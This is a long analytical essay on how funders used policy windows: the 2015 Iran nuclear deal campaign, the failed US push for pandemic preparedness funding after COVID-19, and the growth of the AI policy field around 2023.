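The two advocacy groups received much more in 2015, while the think tanks received the same or less. The list isn't complete, and The Forward's *J Street Scored $576K Grant in White House ‘Echo Chamber’ Push* puts the National Iranian American Council's total higher, at over $281,000. But the pattern makes sense, because by 2015 most of the analysis already existed and the campaign needed people to take it to members of Congress and their voters.

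### Spending, votes and what the money achieved

Opponents spent far more, although estimates vary. WYSU (2015) reported in August that AIPAC and its new group planned to spend between $20 million and $40 million, against $5 million for J Street. The Intercept (2015) put opponents' television spending at well over $40 million. The most careful count, Clifton's *AIPAC Spent $14.5 Million on TV Ads during Iran Deal Debate*, drew on more than 700 broadcasters' disclosures. It found that AIPAC's group had spent at least $14.5 million on the four main broadcast networks, not counting cable, and cited a report that the group had raised nearly $30 million.

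Ploughshares claimed in its annual report that opponents outspent supporters by at least ten to one, which looks high. Even the top of AIPAC's planned spending range was eight times J Street's budget, and other supporters were spending too. Americans United for Change, for instance, bought half a million dollars of television time, according to Next TV's *Iran Deal Backers Buy TV Ad Flight*. A ratio between four and eight to one fits most of the figures better.

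The opponents still lost. On 10 September, all 54 Republican senators but only four Democrats voted to end debate on the resolution of disapproval, two votes short of the 60 needed. Two later attempts also failed. The House voted 269 to 162 against a resolution approving the deal, but that vote did not stop the deal.

It is unknown whether Ploughshares' money changed any of these votes. The Senate vote was narrow, but the deal had further protection. If two more senators had switched, the resolution could have come to a vote, but Obama would have vetoed it. He needed only 34 senators to sustain a veto and had 42 (Reuters, 2015). To override him, opponents would have had to win over nine of those 42 and, if House members voted as they had on approval, about 19 more representatives. The campaign therefore saved the deal only if at least nine of the senators and about 19 of the representatives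 who backed the deal would have opposed it without the campaign.

There are other good explanations for why they held. Obama telephoned Democrats from his holiday house, asking members of his own party to back his main foreign policy initiative. *Lobbying Fight Over Iran Nuclear Deal Centers on Democrats* (Davis, 2015) describes how the White House and the outside groups worked together. The groups met every week at Ploughshares' Washington office, and the White House relied on supportive experts and former officials it called "validators". Three dozen retired generals and admirals signed a letter for the deal. J Street worked to reassure Democrats that Jewish voters and donors would not punish them. Since the president and the groups were lobbying the same people at the same time, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

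Jordan and Loehrke counted 1,194 supportive editorials, opinion articles and letters in 2015, and more than 2.7 million emails, petition signatures and calls from constituents. But they acknowledged that their partners rarely knew how far any of it had affected a lawmaker's decision. The activity counts don't support the stronger claim made by the chair of Ploughshares' board in Ploughshares Fund's *Annual Report 2015* (2015), where she credited civil society with an "absolutely critical role" in "tipping the scales".

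Teles and Schmitt doubt that anyone can settle such questions for a single campaign. They compare the 2010 American health care law with the failed attempt in the same Congress to cap carbon emissions. Both efforts had years of preparation, wide coalitions and a lot of money, and they think the difference in outcome may have been mostly luck. They advise funders to judge a whole portfolio of grants over a long period, and organisations by how well they adapt. That is sensible, but it doesn't give a funder a figure for the marginal value of $2 million in a summer like that of 2015. Ploughshares' account also doesn't identify any failed grants, so it doesn't show how quickly returns fell as spending rose.

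### The "echo chamber" criticism

In May 2016 *The New York Times Magazine* published a profile of Ben Rhodes, an Obama adviser who had led the White House's communications on the Iran nuclear deal. "We created an echo chamber," he said, adding that outside experts had repeated what the White House gave them to say. He named Ploughshares as one of the groups the White House had used. Within weeks, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform held a hearing, *White House Narratives on the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2016). The Associated Press then reported that Ploughshares had given National Public Radio (NPR) $100,000 in 2015. The Washington Times (2016) reported that Ploughshares' grants to NPR since 2010 had been specifically tied to Iran.

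Critics saw a foundation paying for research, press coverage and lobbying on one side of a public argument. Lee Smith made the case most forcefully in The Weekly Standard's *Ploughshares and the Iran Deal Echo Chamber*, where he accused Ploughshares of deceiving the public on the government's behalf. His best evidence came from the Institute for Science and International Security, a technical group that did not oppose a negotiated agreement. Its staff had left a Ploughshares email list because they thought the effort to shape a common position there too often led to poor analysis. They also suspected groupthink when several groups on the list later made similar errors about Iran's uranium.

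Ploughshares Fund replied that it had supported the deal on its merits. Its *Setting the Record Straight* says that it was promoting negotiations long before Obama took office and that it opposed his $1 trillion plan for new nuclear weapons. Both Ploughshares and NPR denied that the grants influenced coverage. In a separate statement, Ploughshares said that it had funded only about one-eighth of the members of the Iran strategy group it led, and pointed out that its grantees, which included the same Institute, had diverse views.

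The record supports Ploughshares on where the campaign came from. *REVEALED* (Lake, 2016), a critical article based on leaked emails, found that the network began campaigning four years before the deal, before the real negotiations had started, so the White House can't have invented the campaign in 2015. The cooperation wasn't secret either, since Davis had reported it in *The New York Times* the previous August and used the phrase "echo chamber". But the complaint about groupthink is harder to dismiss. The shared lists and weekly meetings that let Ploughshares place money quickly also made it easier for errors to spread and harder for outsiders to treat the groups as independent. Credibility is part of policy capacity, so a campaign that wins a vote this way may leave the field with less capacity for the next one.

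### After the vote

The deal took effect in January 2016. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from it, while Iran was in full compliance, according to Ploughshares' *No War With Iran* (2026). The campaign had won by keeping enough Democratic votes to block congressional disapproval, and no Republican senator had supported the deal. That let the deal start but gave the next president little reason to keep it. A broader coalition might not have saved it, and the campaign probably could not have built one in 60 days. Teles and Schmitt urge funders to ask whether advocates have a plausible plan for protecting what they win, and on that test the campaign looks much weaker than it did in September 2015.

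The network survived. Ploughshares Fund's *$400,000 in Emergency Grants to Promote Peace and Security* records that, during a later scare over war with Iran, the board approved $390,000 for six organisations, including J Street's education fund and the lobbying arms of MoveOn and the National Iranian American Council. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Ploughshares said that years of trust between its partners let them respond immediately. The partners did not prevent the war, which lasted until a memorandum of understanding in June. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that in November Trump said the United States did not need a deal with Iran and told his vice-president to turn from the negotiations to domestic issues.

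## Pandemic policy after COVID-19

By September 2021, COVID-19 had killed at least 642,000 Americans. The president wanted to spend heavily on preparing for the next pandemic, his party controlled both chambers of Congress, and specialists had detailed proposals. Advocates rarely get a better opportunity, yet over the next three years Congress approved very little of the new money the White House requested. It did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but by mid-2025 the office had no staff.

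| When | What the White House sought | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | $30 billion for preparedness, in the Build Back Better bill | Considered cutting it to $5 billion by the summer |
| September 2021 | $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, at least $15 billion of it in Build Back Better | Cut $15.8 billion to $3 billion in House drafts, then did not pass the bill |
| March 2022 | $22.5 billion to keep fighting COVID-19 | Reduced it to about $15 billion, then dropped that from a $1.5 trillion package |
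| 2022 | $88.2 billion over five years | Did not provide it |
| 2023 | $20 billion over five years | Had not provided it by January 2024 |

### From $65 billion to $3 billion

The White House first proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in Build Back Better, President Biden's large package of social and climate spending. Congressional Democrats were soon considering much less, as The Hill's *Democrats consider scaling back new funds to fight next pandemic* reported that summer.

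On 3 September the administration published its American Pandemic Preparedness Plan. Eric Lander, Biden's science adviser, explained it to reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2021). The plan covered vaccines, treatments and tests, early warning of outbreaks, public health systems, stockpiles and laboratory safety. A single full-time office, "Mission Control", would manage it like the Apollo programme. The White House wanted at least $15 billion of the plan's $65.3 billion immediately, through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a spending bill with a simple majority. Lander said he was "very optimistic" about the talks with Congress. The plan raised the long-term figure but halved the White House's request for that year.

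Preparedness funding fell from $15.8 billion in the House version of 27 September to $3 billion by 10 November, according to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021). Party leaders were halving the whole bill, from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, but cut preparedness by 81%. They cut a larger allocation for health departments, clinics and medical training by 55%. Some of that money would also help in a pandemic, and The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* included $7 billion of it in a preparedness total of about $10 billion. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed the $7 billion but worried that without the rest of its funding the plan would be just "a smart unfunded mandate".

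Congress did not provide even the $3 billion. The bill stalled in the Senate, and the narrower Inflation Reduction Act, passed in its place in August 2022, left out the preparedness money.

The administration had also asked for $22.5 billion to keep fighting COVID-19 itself. Congressional leaders cut this to about $15 billion, and in March 2022 they dropped it from a spending package that also contained aid for Ukraine. An official had warned that testing capacity could fall by half without the money, according to The Week's *A lack of pandemic funding means 'playing with an infectious disease fire'*.

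The White House then raised its long-term request to $88.2 billion over five years as mandatory funding, which does not have to compete in Congress's annual spending bills. In Big Cities Health Coalition's *Coalition Strongly Supports Comprehensive Funding for Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense*, health organisations urged Congress to approve the full sum. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged in *The Worst Is Over* that the funding had "fallen woefully short". The administration next requested $20 billion, which Congress had not approved by January 2024, when Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* was published.

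The administration did secure $5 billion for Project NextGen, which was to develop better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. But according to CSIS, the 2023 deal to raise the federal debt ceiling cancelled $27 billion of unspent COVID-19 funds and limited spending growth to 1% for two years.

Axios (2024) reported small gains in the March 2024 spending package. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which works with companies on vaccines and treatments for emergencies, got another $65 million. The national stockpile got $15 million and medical supply chains got $10 million. These increases total $90 million, about half of one percent of an average year's spending under the $88.2 billion request. The same package cancelled a further $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money.

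### The office that Congress created

The main legislative success, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, cost little. Congress put much of it into its annual spending bill in December 2022. Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, had been negotiating pandemic legislation since at least the previous autumn. The act created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, with a staff of up to 25, to advise the president and coordinate federal agencies. It also required Senate confirmation for directors of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from 2025. But CSIS's *Battling Biological Threats* (2023) notes that Congress did not require states to share their data with the CDC, because the subject was still too politically sensitive.

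Like the cybersecurity recommendations that Congress passed in its defence bill in 2020, these measures passed during a scheduled policy window. Their sponsors needed little money, but they did need a place in a bill that Congress had to pass anyway.

The office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and surgeon. Its staff peaked at 15, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, or at more than 20, according to a former leader of the office writing for Think Global Health. The staff coordinated the federal response to mpox and bird flu and wrote a playbook for future outbreaks. Six remained when Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and all had left by the end of June.

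Congress had written the office into law, but the new administration left it empty. In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the White House brought in Sara Brenner from the health department to lead the office as its only official. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three policy councils were handling preparedness together. The defence act of December 2022 also required the president to appoint a coordinator for global health security. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists that post as vacant.

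Advocates also missed a window whose date they had known for years. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 underpins BARDA and the rest of the federal emergency health system. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019 but let it lapse in late 2023. According to Reiling (2026), of the Global Health Technologies Coalition, House Republicans and Democrats then introduced rival bills, and a bipartisan agreement in late 2024 fell apart along with the larger health package that contained it. By March 2026 Congress had still not renewed the act, and many of its powers depended on temporary extensions.

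BARDA's budget has fared better than the law behind it. The White House asked for about $654 million for 2026. Senate appropriators instead proposed $1.015 billion, the same as in 2025, according to GHTC's *Senate appropriators advance spending bill rejecting White House cuts to medical research*. That protected existing work but fell far short of the expansion Biden had wanted. BARDA still has no dedicated budget for emerging infectious diseases, for which Reiling cites an estimated need of $775 million. It has mostly paid for that work from emergency bills passed after outbreaks such as Ebola and Zika.

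The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm thinks the United States may now be less prepared than it was a few years ago. In CIDRAP's *The pandemic debate the US isn't having*, he blames the loss of experienced leaders from public health agencies, disruption to research funding and withdrawal from international partnerships. He also regrets that Congress never set up a bipartisan inquiry like the one that followed the September 11 attacks.

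### Who was there to lobby

Biosecurity had more policy capacity in 2021 than the results suggest. Journalists and officials consulted specialists at the Johns Hopkins center, the Bipartisan Policy Center and CSIS. Beth Cameron, who presented the September plan with Lander, had worked on pandemic preparedness in the Obama White House. When the Build Back Better money was in danger, 25 organisations asked for at least $16 billion in the Senate version (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *25 stakeholder groups ask Congress to support the $16 billion funding level*). The signatories included scientific societies, public health laboratories and the biotechnology industry's trade association (Big Cities Health Coalition's *BCHC and Partners Urge Congress to Support $16 billion*).

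Few of these groups could mobilise constituents to pressure members of Congress. Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from New York who wanted more money for BARDA, told The Hill that preparedness had less organised advocacy than other issues and was not as "sexy" as climate change.

Gabe Bankman-Fried founded Guarding Against Pandemics while he was a junior congressional aide, with money from his brother Sam, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The American Prospect reported that Gabe wanted the United States to be able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying an outbreak. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, has the best collection of figures in its profile *Gabe Bankman-Fried*, which draws mainly on reporting by major newspapers. In August 2021 the group ran advertisements in the home states of Joe Manchin and Kyrsten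 Sinema, two Democratic senators whose votes Build Back Better needed. In 2022 it had 26 lobbyists and spent over $1 million on lobbying. It also bought a $3.3 million townhouse near the Capitol, where it held separate receptions for Republicans and Democrats.

The group's lobbying had little room for more funding, but its political action committee still needed money from many smaller donors. In a fundraising post called *Guarding Against Pandemics*, the group's supporters told donors that Sam Bankman-Fried and others already funded the lobbying well. They asked for gifts to the committee instead, because contribution limits prevented a few very rich people from fully funding it.

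The brothers also put $12 million into a California ballot initiative for public health and virus detection, which its backers postponed to 2024 for lack of support. They spent more than $11 million, about ten times the lobbying figure for the year, on Carrick Flynn, a biosecurity expert who lost a Democratic congressional primary in Oregon. According to a Puck article quoted by Election Law Blog, no outside group had ever spent so much on a single House primary.

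After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Gabe Bankman-Fried stepped down from Guarding Against Pandemics. The staff of the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's main charitable fund, resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) reported that ProPublica had received a third of a $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried brothers' family foundation for reporting on pandemic preparedness, and that the rest was on hold. Stanford University took down its announcement of a $1.5 million Future Fund grant for pandemic prevention, according to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?*.

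FTX's collapse can't explain why Build Back Better failed, because Congress had cut most of the bill's preparedness money a year earlier. The PREVENT Pandemics Act passed a month after the collapse. Losing the field's newest large donor may have mattered more in 2023, when the 2006 Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act needed renewing. But there is no evidence in the record that Guarding Against Pandemics could have settled the dispute between House Republicans and Democrats over that law.

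### Why so little passed

Some people in the field blame the health-security groups' own timing. They say the groups had few staff to spare and were so busy trying to slow the spread of COVID-19 that they did not turn to long-term policy until around the middle of 2021, after the best opportunity had passed. The argument is plausible because Congress approved most of its $4.6 trillion in pandemic relief before then, and $30 billion for preparedness would have been a small addition. But the evidence is mostly recollection. Biden had also proposed the $30 billion by spring 2021, so preparedness was on the president's agenda before the supposed late start, and advocates then failed to keep it in the bill.

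A second explanation is that Congress was tired of spending. The dropped COVID-19 money, the cancelled funds and the 2023 spending caps support this, and the explanation fits Downs's issue-attention cycle. But fatigue doesn't explain why preparedness fared much worse than the rest of Build Back Better. Sean McElwee, whose think tank worked with Guarding Against Pandemics, said they were "not asking for much" in a $1.75 trillion bill.

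Preparedness seems to have been too low a priority to survive when leaders had to choose. By one listener's account, Gabe Bankman-Fried later told a conference that Democratic leaders had asked members of Congress for their top three issues in the bill, and that few or none had named preparedness. A former senior Biden official said privately that the White House could not fight effectively for the money because constituents were not demanding it. Both accounts are second-hand, but they fit the size of the cut and what Torres said publicly at the time. They are also compatible with a survey cited by CSIS in which 88% of respondents wanted the federal government to prioritise health security, since voters can want that and still care much more about childcare or drug prices.

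Partisanship explains the later failures better than the first one. Democrats could have passed the Build Back Better money without Republican votes, but they cut it themselves. Republicans then helped pass the PREVENT Pandemics Act. By August 2023, however, 19 Republicans in Congress were opposing a vote on renewing the 2006 act without major reforms. In a letter quoted by Healio, they attacked "tyrannical, incompetent and largely unchecked public health bureaucrats" and demanded that funding return to its level before COVID-19. By then, disputes over masks, vaccines and school closures had become part of the debate over a law that both parties had supported for years.

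The deadliest pandemic in a century, a sympathetic president and 25 organisations together could not secure $3 billion. This could mean that no amount of advocacy would have been enough, but nobody tried a large, patient campaign. Congress left pandemic preparedness out of the Inflation Reduction Act, but the same law gave Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, the power to negotiate drug prices. A commenter on Soares's *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) credits the Medicare provision partly to an eight-year, $100 million campaign by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures. The comparison is imperfect because negotiating drug prices saves the government money, while preparedness costs it money. It still suggests that a long campaign can help an item survive when leaders are cutting a bill.

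### The dispute over warning shots

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, saw work on pandemic policy as practice for AI. In early 2021 he advised people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, to do all they could to improve government policy on biological risk. If advocates could not win a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous) after a pandemic had killed millions, he did not expect them to win international coordination on AI after a warning shot.

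Soares considered the pandemic case far easier than AI, because only a handful of researchers had an interest in defending the experiments, whereas enormous economic forces favour rapid AI development. Yet he concluded in 2022 that, despite "valiant effort", advocates had achieved "approximately nothing". He took seriously the reply that they were too junior and would have more influence after twenty years. But he thought that anyone relying on this had to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

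Other commenters objected that Soares was generalising from one case. Governments had acted forcefully after the September 11 attacks, repaired computer systems before the year 2000 and, through the Nunn-Lugar programme, paid to secure weapons left over from the Soviet Union. One commenter suggested that a government's response depends on factors such as whether a threat affects decision-makers personally, how suddenly the harm arrives and whether possible responses already exist. A defender of Soares answered that controlling advanced AI is harder than any of those tasks. On this view, advocates need evidence that they can get a government to perform better than governments ever have, and COVID-19 was their best chance to provide it.

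A policy advocate in the United Kingdom described the opposite experience. In 2020 the advocate published a paper for the government on managing risks, when almost nobody else seemed to be working on long-term lessons. Officials were receptive, the government seemed willing to commit to doing better, and the advocate came away thinking that policy work was "easy and impactful and neglected". The advocate's possible explanations for the contrast with America included luck, a more receptive country, campaigns designed more carefully around results, and the Americans not having made much of an effort.

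That last suggestion weakens Soares's argument the most. Commenters asked which campaigns he had in mind and got little in reply. The best-documented American lobbying was for preparedness funding, not for a ban on gain-of-function research, so it did not test whether advocates could win a ban.

The UK account is weak evidence too, because the advocate was judging their own work and a government's willingness to commit does not ensure a lasting policy. The White House was also willing in 2021, when it published a $65 billion plan. The British case shows that a well-prepared outsider could get the government to listen during the pandemic. Showing that such work changes policy would require tracing particular commitments to budgets and rules that survived a change of ministers.

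Later events have complicated Soares's argument, because the pandemic did eventually lead the United States to restrict gain-of-function research. In 2025, five years after the pandemic began, Trump signed an executive order imposing a moratorium. Biosecurity advocates may not deserve much of the credit. The White House presents the policy as part of a break with Biden's lockdowns and vaccine mandates, which suggests that partisan anger over COVID-19 helped to produce it. The order gave the White House science office at most 180 days to issue new guidelines for researchers, but more than a year later it had not done so. The government had too few staff to carry out the policy, and a former official told NOTUS that the people responsible kept leaving.

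Warning shots can therefore have some effect, but COVID-19, though a huge disaster, did not by itself produce lasting budgets or institutions. How far this applies to AI is uncertain. Preparedness failed mainly because it required public spending that few voters demanded. Rules for AI companies would cost the government much less, but a rich industry would have strong reasons to oppose them.

### The international track

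Governments also tried to build preparedness internationally, with slower but somewhat more durable results. The September 2021 plan included $600 million to start a new global fund. Congress removed this money from Build Back Better along with much else, according to Global Health Council's *Exclusion of Pandemic Financing in the Build Back Better Act*. Donors set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank anyway. By 2023 it had raised about $2 billion, against an estimated need of $10 billion a year. In its first round, countries applied for $2.5 billion, but the fund had $350 million to give.

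The World Health Organization's member states spent more than three years negotiating a Pandemic Agreement and adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025 (WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025)). It is not yet in force, because countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Negotiators did not finish the annex in time for the May 2026 assembly, and WHO says the assembly gave them up to another year.

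In September 2026 WHO member states were still debating what should count as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", which laboratories and databases should take part, and who should oversee the system. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that positions were converging and that some delegations saw no reason to rush. In November governments repeated their aim of finishing in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if they meet that deadline, countries will not be able to start signing the agreement until seven years after the pandemic began.

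## The AI policy moment of 2023

The AI policy window of 2023 opened without a disaster. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring many legislators and ministers had seen it write essays and computer code. Some people building such systems were also warning publicly that later versions could be extremely dangerous.

Two open letters carried that warning to a wide audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. That month OpenAI's Sam Altman also told a Senate hearing that companies should need a licence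 to build the most powerful models.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made companies report to the government on how they trained and safety-tested their most powerful models. Two days later, the UK opened the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and 11 countries and the leading companies agreed to work together on safety testing.

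ChatGPT did not meet Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event because it had done no visible harm. Advocates therefore had to ask for rules against dangers that officials could not yet see.

### People already in place

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had funded AI policy work for years. Its largest investment was in the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that received $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021.

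CSET's best-documented contribution to a policy decision came before ChatGPT. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in March 2021 and hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets the government borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China and that Semafor called him one of the policy's key architects. Buchanan told the newspaper that he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. His move from CSET doesn't show that its research or donors determined the policy.

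Matheny went on to run RAND, a large and long-established research organisation. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. On 19 April Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people in a network of policy groups. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee, and Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

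RAND also helped with the executive order, though how much is disputed. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz said the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. He also cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on safety. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

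Cruz opposed the order, and much of his letter accuses RAND of helping the government censor Americans, so he had reason to exaggerate. But Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" expected the next week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. RAND very probably shaped parts of the order. RAND did not get the licensing scheme that Alstott had circulated in April, and it was not the only outside contributor. Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023) credits Stanford fellows with helping to develop the order.

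The Horizon Institute for Public Service gives technical specialists about ten weeks of part-time training, then pays them to work in a government office or think tank for a year or two. Its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had the idea while recruiting for CSET in 2019, when he kept meeting technologists who wanted to work on policy but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and put almost $3 million into its 2022 class, most of which it committed before ChatGPT was released.

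By October 2023 Horizon had fellows in the offices of the three senators who were leading on AI for Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and in the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing law. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI that September. Their influence on policy is much less clear. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow worked on the licensing plan, and Senator Todd Young's office said that its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. When The Chronicle asked for highlights, Zwetsloot cited a fellow who had helped to run the health department's programme of free COVID-19 tests and masks. Horizon lets host offices decide what fellows work on, so its donors can't choose a policy outcome and will rarely be able to trace one to their funding.

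The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which does research and trains newcomers, received $3 million in May 2023. The grant record, Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support* (2023), lists the purpose as general support and doesn't connect the money to any decision. GovAI's training could hardly have turned newcomers into experienced officials in the five months between the grant and the executive order.

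Britain made the clearest use of existing capacity. Its AI taskforce had an initial £100 million and was modelled on the team that bought COVID-19 vaccines, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Its researchers included people from Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and it worked with both groups, as well as RAND and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities. Britain could build a testing team in months partly because a few nonprofits had already worked out how to test models.

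### How fast the field grew

Ian Hogarth, an investor, became chair of the taskforce in June 2023. The taskforce measured its growth by its researchers' total years of experience in frontier AI. The figures below come from its own reports.

| Date | Combined experience |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years (one researcher) |
| 7 September 2023, after 11 weeks | More than 50 years |
| 30 October 2023, after 18 weeks | 150 years |
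| January 2024 | 168 years |

Between the two autumn reports the team added about 14 years of experience a week. From November to January it added one or two.

This measure favours senior people, since one professor can count for as much as five recent graduates. Some early recruits also left quickly. Rumman Chowdhury, whose appointment the taskforce announced in October, had stepped back by the third report. So had David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who had helped plan the research. By then the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which said it had spent the months after the summit consolidating the team. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers.

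The Frontier AI Taskforce struggled to hire even with public money, the prime minister's backing and a summit eight weeks away, conditions few advocacy groups could match. In its second report, the Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because it could not compete with companies on pay (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). It also recruited from companies, universities and the same nonprofits that other funders were trying to expand, so the field grew by less than the table suggests.

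For the American groups, grants are easier to count than staff. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Together with RAND's $15.5 million and GovAI's $3 million, that comes to $30.3 million, less than a third of what CSET alone had received before the window opened. As with Ploughshares and Iran, the surge in funding was smaller than the investment before it.

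Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, so at that rate the 2023 gift would have lasted more than four years. Its fellowship grew mostly after 2023. It had more than a dozen AI fellows at work in October 2023, and Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* later reported over 50 placements. By July 2026 it had more than 100 current and former fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), and over 90% of its alumni had gone on to full-time policy or government jobs. New groups also appeared, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and was a partner of the British taskforce by October 2023, and the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress.

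Open Philanthropy described what was still missing in December. Hazell (2023), in *AI Governance Talent Profiles We’d Like to See*, listed twelve kinds of people that he wanted to attract, drawing partly on conversations with experts in the field. They included:

- policy professionals with years in Washington and a record of changing policy, ideally with both parties
- managers with more than ten years' experience
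- engineers from chip companies
- specialists who had protected a large technology company's data
- national security experts who knew how treaties work.

The list was an invitation to apply for career grants, so it doesn't measure how many jobs were unfilled. But most of these people need a decade of training, so a funder that noticed the gap in December 2022 could only have tried to recruit them from other fields.

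### Privately funded staff in Congress

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which described how far Open Philanthropy's grantees had spread through Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. One of the article's two main complaints was a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its main donor Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of its staff sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight said that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman, asked for full disclosure and compared the arrangement to AIPAC paying for foreign policy staff through an arm's-length foundation.

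Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would draw Congress away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy. She also thought licensing would protect the few companies able to comply with it.

Open Philanthropy replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller rivals. Which side is right depends on the rule's threshold. If it covers only the very largest models, most start-ups escape it until they try to catch up with the leaders, when it becomes an obstacle. The companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman supported it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that it looked like "picking winners". Their disagreement makes it hard to see the proposal as something the industry had bought. Moskovitz also promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back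 into philanthropy.

Horizon said that it had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. The record mostly supports this. According to the Washington Examiner, Horizon placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones, and some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. The one exception is a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, which said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said that they did not need to hold any particular worldview.

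No critic identified a provision that a fellow had written to benefit a donor. Skaggs's point is still a good one, because disclosure would have been a small burden on Horizon. Supporters and critics agreed that the underlying cause was that Congress had too few technical staff of its own.

The funding ties have remained a political issue. Cruz based his 2024 letter on them. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that senior figures in the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Having one dominant funder made the field an easy target for opponents of AI rules, though they would surely have found something else to criticize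 if Horizon had never existed.

### Early warnings and their cost

A more damaging criticism came from Leicht, who worked for the AI policy think tank KIRA and shared the advocates' concerns. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argued that safety groups had tried to do too much with a small policy window.

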